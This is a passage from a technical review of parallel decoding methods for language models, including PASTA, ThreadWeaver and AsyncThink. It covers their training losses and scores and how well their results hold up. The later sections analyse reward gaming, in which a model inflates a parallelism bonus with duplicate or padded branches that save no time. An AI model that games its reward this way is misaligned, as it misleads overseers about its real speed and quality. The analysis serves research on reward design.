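Yang and colleagues did not test the effect of the instruction about redundancy. They reported up to a twofold speedup per generated token, but repetition does not lower this measure because repeated tokens count as output. When they limited the parallel model and an ordinary one to the same sequential length, the parallel model scored 1.87% higher on average over two benchmarks. If its additional tokens had all been copies, they should not have helped. However, the model generated only 1.15 to 1.18 tokens per sequential step, so it had less opportunity for repetition than a model that branches heavily.

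### Letting branches read one another

Another remedy is to let the branches see each other's text. In *Group Think*, each copy of the model can use everything that all the copies have generated so far. When the copies listed names, they began to divide them by origin, with some taking Greek and Roman names and others Chinese or Japanese ones. The prompt had told them to avoid duplicates but had not suggested how. In a programming task, when two copies started on the same component, one often switched to a different component.

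In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of the reasoning model QwQ-32B a shared memory for the text they were generating. The copies took on different subtasks and checked each other's output.

Even when branches can read each other's text, two that start together have nothing to read at the first step, and they may spend some tokens on coordination. Hsu and colleagues gave this as the reason why copies benefited little from reading one another when each could write only a short text. PASTA's example branches have a median length under 40 tokens, so they may be too short to gain much from shared access.

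*Planned Diffusion* (Israel et al.) provides the clearest measurement of the drawbacks of shared access. It compares a version that generates passages independently with one in which each passage can attend to the others during generation.

| Version | Win rate against the ordinary model | Speedup | Average critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages read one another | 49.2% | 1.27× | 160.0 steps |
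| Passages are independent | 44.6% | 1.81× | 155.2 steps |

When passages could read one another, the answers were almost as good as the ordinary model's, but they took about 43% longer to generate than answers with independent passages. The critical path was only 3% longer, so nearly all the extra time came from slower steps, in which every passage has to take account of all the others. The quality gap between linked and independent passages persisted with training, at 4.7 points after two passes through the data and 5.5 after sixteen. Less repetition may explain some of this gap, but passages that can read one another can also agree on terms and avoid contradictions, and the win rate does not separate these effects.

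### Predicting coordinated tokens

A more recent approach shares the translation researchers' goal of producing several tokens in one pass, but lets the choices depend on one another. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, Draxler, Geyer and colleagues (2026) moved the randomness to the start. Their model first draws a random code for each of the next positions and then converts all the codes into tokens together, rather than calculating probabilities and then picking a token.

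In the German example, the first code determines whether the phrase starts with "Danke" or "Vielen". The model uses both that code and the second position's own code to predict the second word, so it can choose "schön" or "Dank" to match the first. The probability of a token xᵢ is P(xᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ), where the u's are the codes. Once the codes are known, the model can produce the tokens at the same time.

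The same network learns two tasks. It predicts each next token in the ordinary way, and its predictions determine which codes could stand for the actual token. It also learns to recover the tokens from their codes in a single pass. The training loss is the sum of the errors on both tasks. A version with 1.3 billion parameters matched or exceeded an identically trained ordinary model on mathematics, coding and following instructions, and generated answers 2.3 to 5.7 times as fast.

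This method solves the independence problem for neighbouring tokens, but not for long branches. Recovering tokens from codes became harder as the sequence grew, so Draxler and colleagues limited each block to 16 tokens and generated the blocks in order. Half of PASTA's example branches were longer than 32 tokens. The method can therefore speed up generation without branches, and each new block can draw on all the text before it.

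## How preference optimisation scores and trains out repetition

PASTA's second training stage kept the attention mask and the short topic labels, but scored the model's own answers for speed and quality. For the first time in training, repetition could count against an answer.

### Scoring the model's own answers

For each prompt in the fine-tuning data, Jin and colleagues had the fine-tuned model generate ten answers, including tags. They sampled at temperature 1, so the model picked each token at random according to its learned probabilities. The answers therefore differ in where they branch, how they label the branches and how long each branch runs. The method depends on this variety because it can only choose among answers the model already produces. If one answer in ten is free of repetition, about 65% of prompts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) will have at least one such answer in their set of ten. If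 only one in a hundred is free of repetition, the figure falls to about 10%.

The speed score is the theoretical speedup S / C, where S is the baseline length and C is the length of the critical path. All ten answers have the same S, so ranking them by speed is the same as ranking them by critical path, shortest first.

For quality, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro compared each sampled answer with two references, the baseline's answer and the original answer from the SlimOrca dataset. It made each comparison twice with the order swapped, which offsets any tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. Each time, Gemini named the better answer and gave a probability between 0 and 1 as its confidence. The quality score is a ratio:

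quality = (total confidence of the wins) / (total confidence of the losses)

Suppose an answer beats the baseline answer in both orders, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.65, and loses to the SlimOrca answer in both orders, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.70. Its quality is (0.70 + 0.65) / (0.80 + 0.70) = 0.9. For 87,000 prompts, this procedure requires about 3.5 million comparisons.

Because the quality score is a ratio, it separates excellent answers from good ones much more sharply than it separates poor answers from terrible ones. Every answer that does worse than its references scores between 0 and 1, while better answers have no upper limit. For example, an answer that wins three comparisons at 0.8 and loses one at 0.6 scores 2.4 / 0.6 = 4, while an answer that loses three at 0.8 and wins one at 0.6 scores 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25. An answer that wins all four comparisons would have a zero denominator,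 and Jin and colleagues do not explain how they handled that case.

The two parts add up to a single number:

score = speedup + λ × quality

The quality weight λ sets how much quality counts relative to speedup. At λ = 2, half a point of quality counts as much as one point of speedup, so an answer twice as fast as the baseline scores the same as one three times as fast if the slower answer's quality is 0.5 points higher. Jin and colleagues trained separate models with λ set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, and another on quality alone.

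For each prompt, they then kept the highest-scoring answer as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example, and discarded the other eight.

### From a pair of answers to a change in the model

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to each question and returns the best one, with no further training. With n = 10, each reply would need ten times the generation plus a round of judging, which would defeat the purpose of parallel decoding. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, developed a way to train a model to produce such answers on the first attempt. They showed that the best of n answers beats a single answer from the same model with probability n / (n + 1), or 91% for n = 10. They also showed that no other method of the same general kind can raise this win rate by more than one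 percentage point without moving further from the original model. In PASTA, winning means getting a higher combined score, so a perfect imitation of best-of-ten would outscore the fine-tuned model 91% of the time without necessarily being better written.

PASTA uses their loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −α · log p(y⁺ | x) + (1 − α) · [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁻ | x) ) − log( p₀(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) − 1/β ]²

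Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns each answer a probability p, and a fixed copy of the starting model assigns it a probability p₀. The starting model comes from supervised fine-tuning and already produces repetitive output.

The imitation term, which is multiplied by α, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model trains on its own best answer instead of one that Gemini split up. Gui and colleagues found that training with this term alone barely improved on the starting model, because it doesn't use the rejected answers.

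The squared term is the preference term, and it comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The first logarithm measures how strongly the current model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and the second measures the same for the starting model. Training pushes the difference between them towards 1/β. Because the error is squared, the loss rises whether the difference is too small or too large.

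That upper limit is the reason for using IPO. An older method, direct preference optimisation, keeps widening the difference when one answer is always preferred. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues considered a starting model that gives two answers equal probability, where one is always preferred. The older method raises the preferred answer's probability to 100%, however strongly the user sets it to stay near the starting model. IPO stops at 62% when its control parameter is 1 and at 99% when it is 0.1. In PASTA, one answer is always preferred, since the score always ranks y⁺ above y⁻.

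A smaller β therefore sets a larger target and lets the model move further from where it started. Jin and colleagues do not give their value, but Gui and colleagues derived the target that matches best-of-n exactly. Picking the best of n multiplies an answer's probability by n·Qⁿ⁻¹, where Q is the share of the starting model's answers that score lower. Averaged over best and worst answers, the log-ratio then shifts by

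(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is 25.5 for n = 10. That looks enormous, because it makes the preferred answer about 100 billion times more probable relative to the rejected one than it was before. But an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens. If both answers are 300 tokens long, raising the probability of each preferred token by about 4% and lowering that of each rejected token by about as much is enough. (Gui and colleagues write the target as 1/(2β), so copying their β into PASTA's formula would double it.)

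The starting model supplies the answers that training compares and serves as the reference from which the loss measures change, two roles that *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates in its analysis of IPO. The second role limits what training on a pair can achieve. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a fixed margin to the starting model's preference, so a model that initially favoured the rejected answer by more than the margin will still favour it after perfect training. This can easily happen when the preferred answer is longer, since every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. It should matter less for repetition, where the rejected answer is usually longer.

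The preference term depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so a model can satisfy it by making both answers less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls further. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones. In their tests on dialogue and summaries, models trained with a preference term alone reached similar win rates only by changing their answers much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average length. In a parallel model such as PASTA, this could bring back the overlong branches that training was supposed to remove. The imitation term prevents this by keeping the preferred answer probable.

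The weight α balances the two terms. PASTA uses 0.005, the value Gui and colleagues recommended. They chose this small value to make the two terms contribute about equally to the loss, but they used eight samples per prompt and a smaller model. The imitation term grows with the length of the answer and the target grows with n, so the balance in PASTA may have been different.

The loss raises or lowers the probability of whole answers, without singling out the repeated sentences. Accidental differences between the answers, such as a choice of synonym, therefore also affect the training. These should mostly cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs, leaving the features that regularly separate high scores from low ones. The size of the score difference has no effect, because the target is the same for narrow and wide wins.

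### How hidden branches can learn to differ

Preference optimisation could stop branches from choosing the same subject, even though the mask still hides them from one another, because a preference score depends on both branches together. In the earlier example about the causes of a war, greedy decoding picked the assassination for both branches, and more supervised fine-tuning would not have helped.

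Suppose answers always score higher when their branches choose different subjects. With the probabilities from that example, the branches choose different subjects in 65% of random samples. The table compares the choices in those samples with the choices in all samples.

| Subject | First branch, all samples | First branch, no clash | Second branch, all samples | Second branch, no clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
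| Assassination | 50% | 46.2% | 40% | 30.8% |
| Alliances | 25% | 26.9% | 30% | 34.6% |
| Arms race | 25% | 26.9% | 30% | 34.6% |

A model that learned to imitate only the samples without a clash would still choose each subject independently. But the second branch's most probable subject would no longer be the assassination, so greedy decoding would go from always producing a clash to never producing one. Under random sampling, the share of answers with a clash would fall only from 35% to 33%.

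The preference term pushes harder in the same direction. The second branch describes the assassination in 57% of the samples that clash and 31% of those that do not. Lowering the probability of the clashing samples and raising that of the others therefore steers this branch away from the assassination. The branches settle into fixed roles without learning to read one another's output.

Training can also reduce repetition through the topic labels. The main thread writes the labels in order, with the earlier ones in its context, so it can produce labels that do not overlap. Training can favour such labels, and also branches that keep to them. Jin and colleagues did not examine which of these changes occurred in their model.

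### Three answers under the score

The three invented answers from the comparison of speed measures show how much the choice of speed term affects the total score. Answer A divides its work without repetition, B repeats nearly the whole answer in each of three long branches, and C adds three short duplicate branches to three useful ones. Suppose the judge gives them qualities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9, and λ is 2. The table shows their total scores with speedup in the formula and with three replacements that Jin and colleagues tried: parallelism, and two averages of parallelism and speedup.

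| Answer | Quality | Score with speedup | Score with harmonic mean | Score with arithmetic mean | Score with parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.50 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| B | 0.6 | 2.20 | 2.68 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| C | 0.9 | 4.11 | 4.93 | 5.38 | 6.65 |

When the score includes speedup, A scores higher than B, so A becomes the preferred answer and B the rejected one. Training on this pair moves the model away from long branches that repeat one another.

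When the score includes parallelism, C scores much higher than A. Its duplicates raise parallelism from A's 2.67 to 4.85, while the judge's lower mark subtracts only 0.2 points. A would score higher only if the weight on quality exceeded about 22. Training on this score would teach the model to add duplicate branches. Even the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, is higher for C in this example.

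A leads C by only 0.39 points under the speedup score. About half of that comes from the judge's lower mark for C, and the rest from the ten main-thread tokens that C needs to start its extra branches. If the judge did not penalise the duplicates and gave both answers 1.0, A would still lead by 0.19. If it rewarded them as extra detail and gave C 1.1, C would win by 4.51 to 4.50.

C ranks between A and B, so it is also left out of the training data. The pair of A and B contains a clean answer for the model to imitate, but no short duplicates for it to avoid. Training directly lowers the probability of an answer like C only when it is the worst of the ten, which is unlikely while the model still produces slow answers like B.

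### Which repetition each term can remove

The speed term's penalty for repetition depends on where the repeated text is. For example, 50 repeated tokens could be added in different places to answer A, which has a 20-token main thread and three branches of 100 tokens. Starting an extra branch takes about three more tokens in the main thread.

| Where the repeated tokens go | Change in speedup | Change in parallelism |
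|---|---|---|
| At the end of one branch | −0.74 | −0.49 |
| At the end of all three branches (50 each) | −0.74 | +0.10 |
| In the main thread, after the branches finish | −0.74 | −0.49 |
| In the main thread, while the branches run | 0 | +0.42 |
| In an extra branch | −0.06 | +0.37 |

In the top three rows, the repetition lengthens the critical path, and the answer loses 0.74 points. At λ = 2, a 0.37 drop in quality would lower the score by the same amount. The speed term penalises this kind of repetition whether or not the judge detects it.

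The penalty for extra tokens is smaller for slower answers. Fifty extra tokens reduce A's speedup from 2.50 to 1.76, but reduce B's only from 1.00 to 0.86, because B's critical path is already 300 tokens long. If all ten samples for a prompt are as slow as B, their speeds differ little and the choice of pair depends largely on the judge's verdict. The speed term has the most influence when at least one sample is fast.

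It also does not distinguish repeated text from useful text. A 30-token answer without any branches has a speedup of 300 / 30 = 10. If it loses every comparison, its quality is 0 and its score is 10, more than twice A's. Losing comparisons cannot lower the score below the speedup, because quality is never negative, so A would score higher only if λ were above 7.5. Jin and colleagues suggested that the judge's preference for longer, more detailed answers kept the model from cutting its answers short in this way. The sampling probably helped too, since ten attempts at a question that normally takes 300 tokens will seldom include one of 30.

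In the bottom two rows of the table, the repetition is barely penalised because it stays off the critical path. The score does not include the total number of tokens T, so only the quality term can penalise this repetition.

That term is Gemini's rating of the whole answer, which reflects accuracy, completeness and style as well as repetition. Gemini may rate an answer lower for making the same point twice, or higher for being thorough. Raising λ amplifies either effect. A direct measure of redundancy would compare the branches with one another, for instance by counting the facts or phrases they share, but PASTA's score includes no such comparison. A short branch that restates its neighbour in different words therefore lowers the score appreciably only if Gemini treats the restatement as a flaw.

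## What the PASTA experiments found

Jin and colleagues measured how fast each finished PASTA model answered and how a judge model rated its answers. They did not count repetition in these tests, and PASTA's training score had no term for it. They drew their conclusion about repetition from the gap between parallelism and speed.

### How the tests worked

Every model in the main tests started from Gemma 7B, which Google released in 2024 and which has about seven billion parameters. Jin and colleagues tried three learning rates and three lengths of training, and kept the combination that gave the sequential baseline the highest quality. They used the same settings for the parallel models, which should, if anything, make those models look slightly worse. However, they chose the settings using AlpacaEval, the benchmark they also used for the final results.

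AlpacaEval consists of 805 open-ended instructions from five older collections. For each one, a judge model compares a system's answer with a reference answer, here the sequential baseline's. A statistical correction for the judge's bias toward longer answers gives a length-controlled win rate, where 50% means equal quality. The baseline was a modest standard, with a win rate of 38% against Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 7B.

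Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the answers used in preference training and also judged outputs during development. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the final results, to guard against reward hacking. A model that had only learned to produce what Gemini in particular overrates would gain little from this under a different judge. Qualities that both judges overrate could still inflate the results.

The models generated their answers on H100 GPUs, one request at a time, with greedy decoding. The researchers ran each request twice and timed only the second run to exclude compilation time. The baseline ran on the same interpreter as the parallel models.

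The experiments also included the two earlier systems based on hand-written rules. Jin and colleagues rebuilt APAR's rules for lists and paragraphs, then trained an APAR model from Gemma 7B on the same answers. Skeleton-of-Thought gave no speedup on the sequential baseline, and they suspected that the baseline followed instructions too poorly for a prompt-based method. On Google's instruction-tuned Gemma, Skeleton-of-Thought was 1.61 times as fast as ordinary decoding, but its win rate fell by 12 points.

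### The early model's missing speedup

After supervised fine-tuning alone, PASTA's answers had high theoretical parallelism but no significant speedup. Jin and colleagues plotted both values but did not state them in the text. They reported that after preference optimisation, the models' measured speedups were "commensurate with their theoretical parallelism".

This indicates how long the answers are relative to the baseline's, because parallelism divided by theoretical speedup is T / S. The same relation holds for the averages because the geometric mean of a ratio is the ratio of the geometric means. A model whose average parallelism matches its average speedup therefore writes about as much text as the baseline, and the early model must have written considerably more. Preference optimisation evidently removed most of the extra text.

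The later models also do not seem to have gained their speed mainly by shortening their answers, since their speedup would then have exceeded their parallelism. But "commensurate" is imprecise, so some shortening is possible.

The lengths cannot show whether the surplus text was repetition, useful detail or padding. Jin and colleagues may have recognised the repetition by reading the outputs, but they published no examples or count of it.

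The 2025 PASTA paper calls the fault "redundant content", while Jin's 2026 thesis calls it "redundant parallel branches". The thesis omits the paper's claim that the redundancy hurt quality. It also drops the word "effectively" from the paper's statement that preference optimisation mitigates the problem. The thesis reports the same experiments and adds no measurement of repetition.

The two descriptions suggest somewhat different faults. Duplicate branches can inflate parallelism while barely affecting speed, as in the invented answer C. The early model could only have been slow if there was extra text on the critical path, which fits the 2025 statement that redundancy hurt speed. The paper explains the slowness better, though the thesis is more specific about where the repetition was.

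### Speed against quality

Jin and colleagues trained one model for each of four quality weights, and a fifth on quality alone. They stated results for three of the five models and plotted the rest. The table's win rate for λ = 2 comes from their statement that it was 4.3 points above APAR's.

| Model | Realised speedup | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential baseline | 1.00× | 50.0% |
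| PASTA, quality only | 1.21× | 52.3% |
| PASTA, λ = 2 | 1.62× | about 45.5% |
| PASTA, λ = 1 | 1.93× | 42.9% |
| APAR | 1.60× | 41.2% |

The fastest model cuts the typical waiting time by almost half, but it loses about four comparisons for every three it wins. Most of the drop in quality comes with the first part of the gain in speed. Moving from the quality-only model to λ = 2 lowers the win rate by 6.8 points and raises the speedup by 0.41. Moving from λ = 2 to λ = 1 lowers the win rate by only another 2.6 points and raises the speedup by another 0.31.

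Jin and colleagues described the results more favourably in the conference proceedings abstract, reporting a significant speedup "while maintaining the same generation quality". Among the models with stated results, only the slowest fits that description. The abstract of the paper's longer version gives the full range of quality changes, from a 2.2% gain to a 7.1% loss.

At λ = 2, PASTA is about as fast as APAR and clearly better in quality, which Jin and colleagues attributed to APAR's rules, since these can split text that is not independent. At λ = 1, PASTA's quality is close to APAR's and its speedup is 20.6% higher, which they attributed to PASTA's ability to start a branch anywhere in an answer.

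Another possible explanation is that these PASTA models had learned from judgements of quality and speed, while the APAR model had only supervised fine-tuning. The early PASTA model is the fairer comparison because it also had only supervised fine-tuning. Its learned tags made it hardly faster than the baseline, while APAR's hand-written rules made it 1.6 times as fast. PASTA's advantage appeared only after preference training, and nobody has tested how much APAR would gain from similar training.

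### The model trained on quality alone

The quality-only model was 1.21 times as fast as the baseline, although its training never rewarded speed. This may be because Gemini gave repetitive answers lower ratings, so training on those ratings removed some repetition and shortened the critical path.

If so, the judge's scores account for part of the speedup, though probably the smaller part. The model with λ = 1 is about 1.6 times as fast as the quality-only model (1.93 / 1.21), and their training differs only in the speed term. Reduced repetition may not explain all of this difference, because the speed term also rewards a model for branching more often, dividing the work more evenly and leaving out useful detail. The early model may also have had a small speedup already, in which case quality training added less than 21%.

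Counting the repeated text in output from the early model, the quality-only model and the λ = 1 model would settle the matter. If the quality-only model repeated as little text as the λ = 1 model, the judge's ratings would be enough to remove the repetition, and the speed term would mainly improve the division of work.

The 52.3% win rate also does not show that parallel decoding improves answers, because the baseline had no preference training. An ordinary model trained to imitate the best of its own ten answers would probably also beat that baseline, perhaps by more. Comparing the quality-only model with such a model would show how much parallel decoding lowers answer quality.

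If each of the 805 comparisons were a simple win or loss, the standard error would be about 1.8 points. AlpacaEval's graded judgements should make it smaller, but a lead of 2.3 points is still weak evidence of better quality. The 7.1-point deficit at λ = 1 is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Changes over two rounds

Jin and colleagues planned two rounds of preference optimisation but stopped 60% of the way through the second for lack of time. They compared the models at five points: before the first round, 10% into it, at its end, and 10% and 60% into the second round. At every point after the start, they tested all four quality weights.

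The first 10% of round one mainly made the models faster. Training between 10% and 60% of round two mainly improved quality. Each stage improved the trade-off between speed and quality. The gains shrank as training went on, but Jin and colleagues saw no sign that they had stopped.

The scoring rule would produce the early jump in speed if the first model often repeated itself at length, because that model's slowest samples would become the rejected answers. Once these repetitive answers are rare, the judge's ratings determine more of the pairs.

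That explanation fits the order of the gains, but Jin and colleagues did not report how parallelism or answer length changed between stages. The early jump could also have come from better use of the sync tag, for example. Because the second round ended early, the claim that improvement had not stopped is based on little more than a round and a half.

### Four ways to score efficiency

An experiment on the scoring rule provides the clearest evidence about the training signal. Jin and colleagues rescored their existing sampled answers using four measures of efficiency: theoretical speedup, theoretical parallelism, and the harmonic and arithmetic means of the two. Each score also included the quality term. They then trained one model on each resulting set of preference pairs for a single round.

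The model whose efficiency term measured only parallelism had a poor speedup. It had the same starting point, sampled answers and loss as the others, and its score also included Gemini's quality ratings. Preference optimisation therefore does not by itself make a parallel model fast. The efficiency term has to measure something that redundant text cannot raise.

This is also the best reason to think that the speed term mattered in the main experiment. It does not prove that the parallelism-trained model was slow because it repeated itself, since Jin and colleagues did not examine the text it generated.

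The harmonic mean, which includes parallelism, did about as well as speedup alone, although it should discourage a model from simply writing less. Jin and colleagues suggested that Gemini's tendency to favour longer answers already discouraged this, and they chose speedup alone because it was simpler.

If that is right, the correction depends on the judge's bias toward longer answers. With an unbiased judge, or one biased toward brevity, the same score might produce fast but thin answers. The experiments used only one training judge, so they cannot show how much the judge's bias matters.

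### The first stage on other models

Two later projects repeated PASTA's first stage, or part of it, on other base models. Neither added the preference stage.

Israel and colleagues used Dream-7B, an ordinary Qwen language model further trained to generate text by diffusion. They compared their system with a PASTA model that had only supervised fine-tuning, because theirs had no preference optimisation either. The thesis gives the results on AlpacaEval, with sequential decoding as the quality reference.

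| Method on Dream-7B | Average time per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential decoding | 6.27 s | 50.0% |
| PASTA, supervised fine-tuning only | 5.74 s | 26.1% |
| Skeleton-of-Thought | 3.10 s | 40.7% |

PASTA's model was 9% faster than sequential decoding, but its answers were much worse. Skeleton-of-Thought, which had given no speedup on the Gemma baseline, took just over half as long as PASTA and produced better answers. The weakness of PASTA's first stage is therefore not limited to Gemma. It is unclear whether the cause was the same, because Israel and colleagues did not report the model's parallelism or check its answers for repetition.

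They had concluded that the model failed to learn what the tags meant. In the thesis, Jin replaced this with the weaker claim that, without further training, the model "does not strategically use the annotation language". The new wording allows for the possibility that the model understands the tags but places them badly.

The second project, *ASPD* (2025) from Tencent's Youtu team, introduced a competing method of parallel decoding and compared several ways of preparing its training data. PASTA's code was not public, so the team gave the annotation prompt from the PASTA paper to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. A judge model then scored the resulting systems' answers.

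| Training data | Quality score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.21 | 53.2 |
| PASTA's annotation prompt | 4.98 | 106.8 |
| *ASPD*'s own method | 7.64 | 104.2 |

Of the systems compared, the model trained on PASTA-style data generated the most tokens per second and had the lowest quality. The early PASTA model also had high parallelism and poor answers. Repeated tokens also raise the number of tokens per second, and the comparison does not include the time per answer, so the model may have saved its users less time than the doubled rate suggests.

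*ASPD* attributes the low score mainly to the lack of a check that the branches are independent. Its method asks a model to verify each group of branches three times, and turns the group back into ordinary text unless all three verdicts agree. It also checks that the branches together cover the whole answer and favours examples with more parallel text, so the large difference in quality cannot be credited to the independence check alone. Still, the result suggests that better examples might prevent some of the damage that PASTA left for its second stage to repair.

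### What nobody measured

The most important missing number is the rate of duplication before and after preference optimisation. Each model had already answered 805 prompts, so the researchers could have counted repeated statements by comparing each branch with the other branches and the main thread. Matching the baseline's length does not rule out repetition, because a model could, for example, use 60 of its 300 tokens on duplicates and leave out 60 tokens of useful detail.

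The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For the fastest model, the geometric mean speedup is 1.93 and the arithmetic mean is 2.6. If the logarithms of the speedups follow a bell curve, the model was slower than the baseline on about a fifth of the prompts. For the quality-only model, with means of 1.21 and 1.57, the share is about two fifths on the same assumption. These are rough estimates, and some of the slow cases would be prompts where the baseline gave a short answer. They are still consistent with long repetition surviving on a sizeable group of prompts.

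The evidence for the correction comes from one base model and one benchmark. AlpacaEval consists mostly of everyday requests, many of which call for lists or explanations that divide easily. Jin and colleagues did not test the models separately on mathematics or programming, where a branch is more likely to depend on another branch's result and may recompute it. They also ran one request at a time, when duplicate branches add little time.

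The PASTA experiments also did not test whether the repetition would return if the corrected models were trained further on other tasks. Developers often fine-tune a model again to add a skill or change its style, and ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise repetition between branches.

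## Rewards for parallel reasoning threads

PASTA's preference stage trained on a fixed set of answer pairs the model had already written. If none of those answers used a particular kind of padding, training on them could not reward it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a new batch of problems after each training step. A habit that slightly raises the score becomes more common in later batches, where the model may produce more extreme versions of it.

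ThreadWeaver's training ran for 350 such steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 problems per step. The total of 44,800 attempts is about a twentieth of the 870,000 answers needed for PASTA's pairs, but the attempts came from 350 successive versions of the model. If a habit appears in 1% of attempts and each step raises its odds by 5%, it will appear in more than half of attempts after 100 steps.

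PASTA's loss also includes a fixed target for how much the model changes from its starting point. ThreadWeaver's loss has neither this target nor the penalty that developers often add to keep a model close to its starting point, so what the model learns depends heavily on the reward.

### ThreadWeaver's speed bonus

The reward for an attempt at a mathematics problem is 0 if the final answer is wrong. If it is right, then

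reward = 1 + min(0.5 × η, 0.2)

η = 1 − C / T

C is the length of the longest thread, counted along the critical path, and T is the total number of tokens. The ratio η is the share of the text that lies off the critical path. It contains the same information as self-parallelism (T / C), so it has the same weakness of not comparing the answer with a sequential one.

On the AIME24 problems, the finished model's longest thread averaged 16,900 tokens and its total output averaged 21,100. The table starts from these averages and shows how several changes would affect the bonus for a correct answer.

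| Change to the answer | Longest thread | Total tokens | Bonus | Change in waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,900 | 21,100 | 0.10 | – |
| Divide the same text more evenly | 12,600 | 21,100 | 0.20 | −25% |
| Add 7,100 duplicate tokens to shorter threads | 16,900 | 28,200 | 0.20 | none |
| Add 4,000 tokens of padding to each of two threads, including the longest | 20,900 | 29,100 | 0.14 | +24% |
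| Remove 2,000 redundant tokens from shorter threads | 16,900 | 19,100 | 0.06 | none |

Duplicating text off the critical path doubles the bonus without saving any time, and gives the same bonus as dividing the work well enough to cut the waiting time by a quarter. Padding two threads at once raises the bonus even though it slows the answer. Removing duplicates from the shorter threads lowers the reward.

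The cap takes effect when η reaches 0.4, at which point the total length is 1.67 times that of the longest thread and further duplicates don't raise the bonus. Without the cap, a model could raise its bonus to 0.29 by filling the rest of the 40,000 tokens allowed per attempt with duplicates. But the average answer's total length is only 1.25 times that of its longest thread, so the cap still leaves room for those 7,100 duplicate tokens.

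The cap also limits how much accuracy the model can give up without lowering its average reward. If a model that is right 79.9% of the time could double its bonus from 0.10 to 0.20, its average reward would stay the same at an accuracy of 73.2%. A larger bonus would offset a larger loss of accuracy.

Training applies the same score to every token in an attempt. Lian and colleagues showed mathematically that this is the correct way to optimise a reward for the whole attempt, but it also makes any duplicates in a high-scoring attempt more likely, along with the useful reasoning.

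Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, used a similar bonus to train AsyncThink, in which a main thread hands sub-questions to workers run by the same model. The bonus rises with the average number of workers active at each step, up to a cap. They added the cap to stop the model from gaming the measure, which they said is usually easier than answering correctly. A worker counts as active whatever it writes, so duplicated work still raises the bonus until it reaches the cap.

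AsyncThink also adds the bonus to wrong answers. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, only their bonuses can differ, so training pushes the model towards keeping more workers busy. In ThreadWeaver, all these attempts would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. One AsyncThink task does discourage repetition directly. The model has to find four different ways of combining given numbers to reach a target, and its accuracy score counts only distinct correct solutions.

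### When the bonus outweighed correctness

A cap of 0.2 should keep the bonus small beside the 1 point for a correct answer. Lian and colleagues found that a standard step in reinforcement learning can undo this. Training compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same problem, usually by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, four with a bonus of 0.10 and four with 0.12. Subtracting the mean leaves scores of +0.01 and −0.01, and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.01, turns these into +1 and −1. Now suppose four attempts are correct with a bonus of 0.10 and four are wrong. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.55 and −0.55, and dividing by the standard deviation again gives +1 and −1. A trivial difference in the bonus therefore affects the model as strongly as the difference between right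 and wrong. Reducing the weight on the bonus would not help, because the division cancels the weight.

Groups in which every attempt is correct become more common as the model improves. For a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, all eight attempts are correct in 43% of groups. Lian and colleagues therefore subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. They compared the two methods on AIME24.

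| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest thread | Ratio of total to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 1.61 |
| Subtract the mean only | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 1.25 |

The model trained with division was much more parallel by its own token counts, but it was less accurate and its longest thread was 11% longer. Lian and colleagues explained that training had favoured acceleration at the expense of correctness. However, training had increased the ratio in the reward without accelerating the answers, which took more steps.

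The two models receive almost the same reward. Their average lengths imply a bonus of about 0.19 for the first and 0.10 for the second, which combine with their accuracies to give average rewards of roughly 0.89 and 0.88. These estimates are rough because the bonus depends on the lengths of individual answers, but they suggest that a model could get worse at both goals without losing reward.

Of the 9,000 extra tokens in the first model's answers, about 7,200 were off the critical path, where duplicates would raise the bonus most. Lian and colleagues did not show that these tokens were duplicates, and they could have been failed attempts at other approaches. The lower accuracy does not prove that the extra text was useless either, because the answers averaged 30,100 tokens, so many were near the 40,000-token limit and some may have been cut off.

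### Looking for duplicates in ThreadWeaver's output

Lian and colleagues considered whether a model might create redundant branches to inflate its bonus, but they "did not see clear evidence" of this in their experiments. They credited the good examples used in supervised fine-tuning, the limit on total tokens, and the small, capped bonus. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists a similar fault in groups of agents as "pseudo-parallelism".

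The finished model's token counts support the view that it did not learn to exploit the reward. Its ratio of 1.25 on AIME24 is close to the 1.22 in the examples it trained on before reinforcement learning, although those covered different problems. It earned only about half of the available bonus, whereas a model exploiting the reward should have moved closer to the cap.

The model trained with division moved close to the cap. The reported comparison changed only the normalisation, so the other safeguards were presumably the same in both runs, and they did not keep the ratio down. How training scaled the bonus seems to have mattered more than the three safeguards Lian and colleagues listed.

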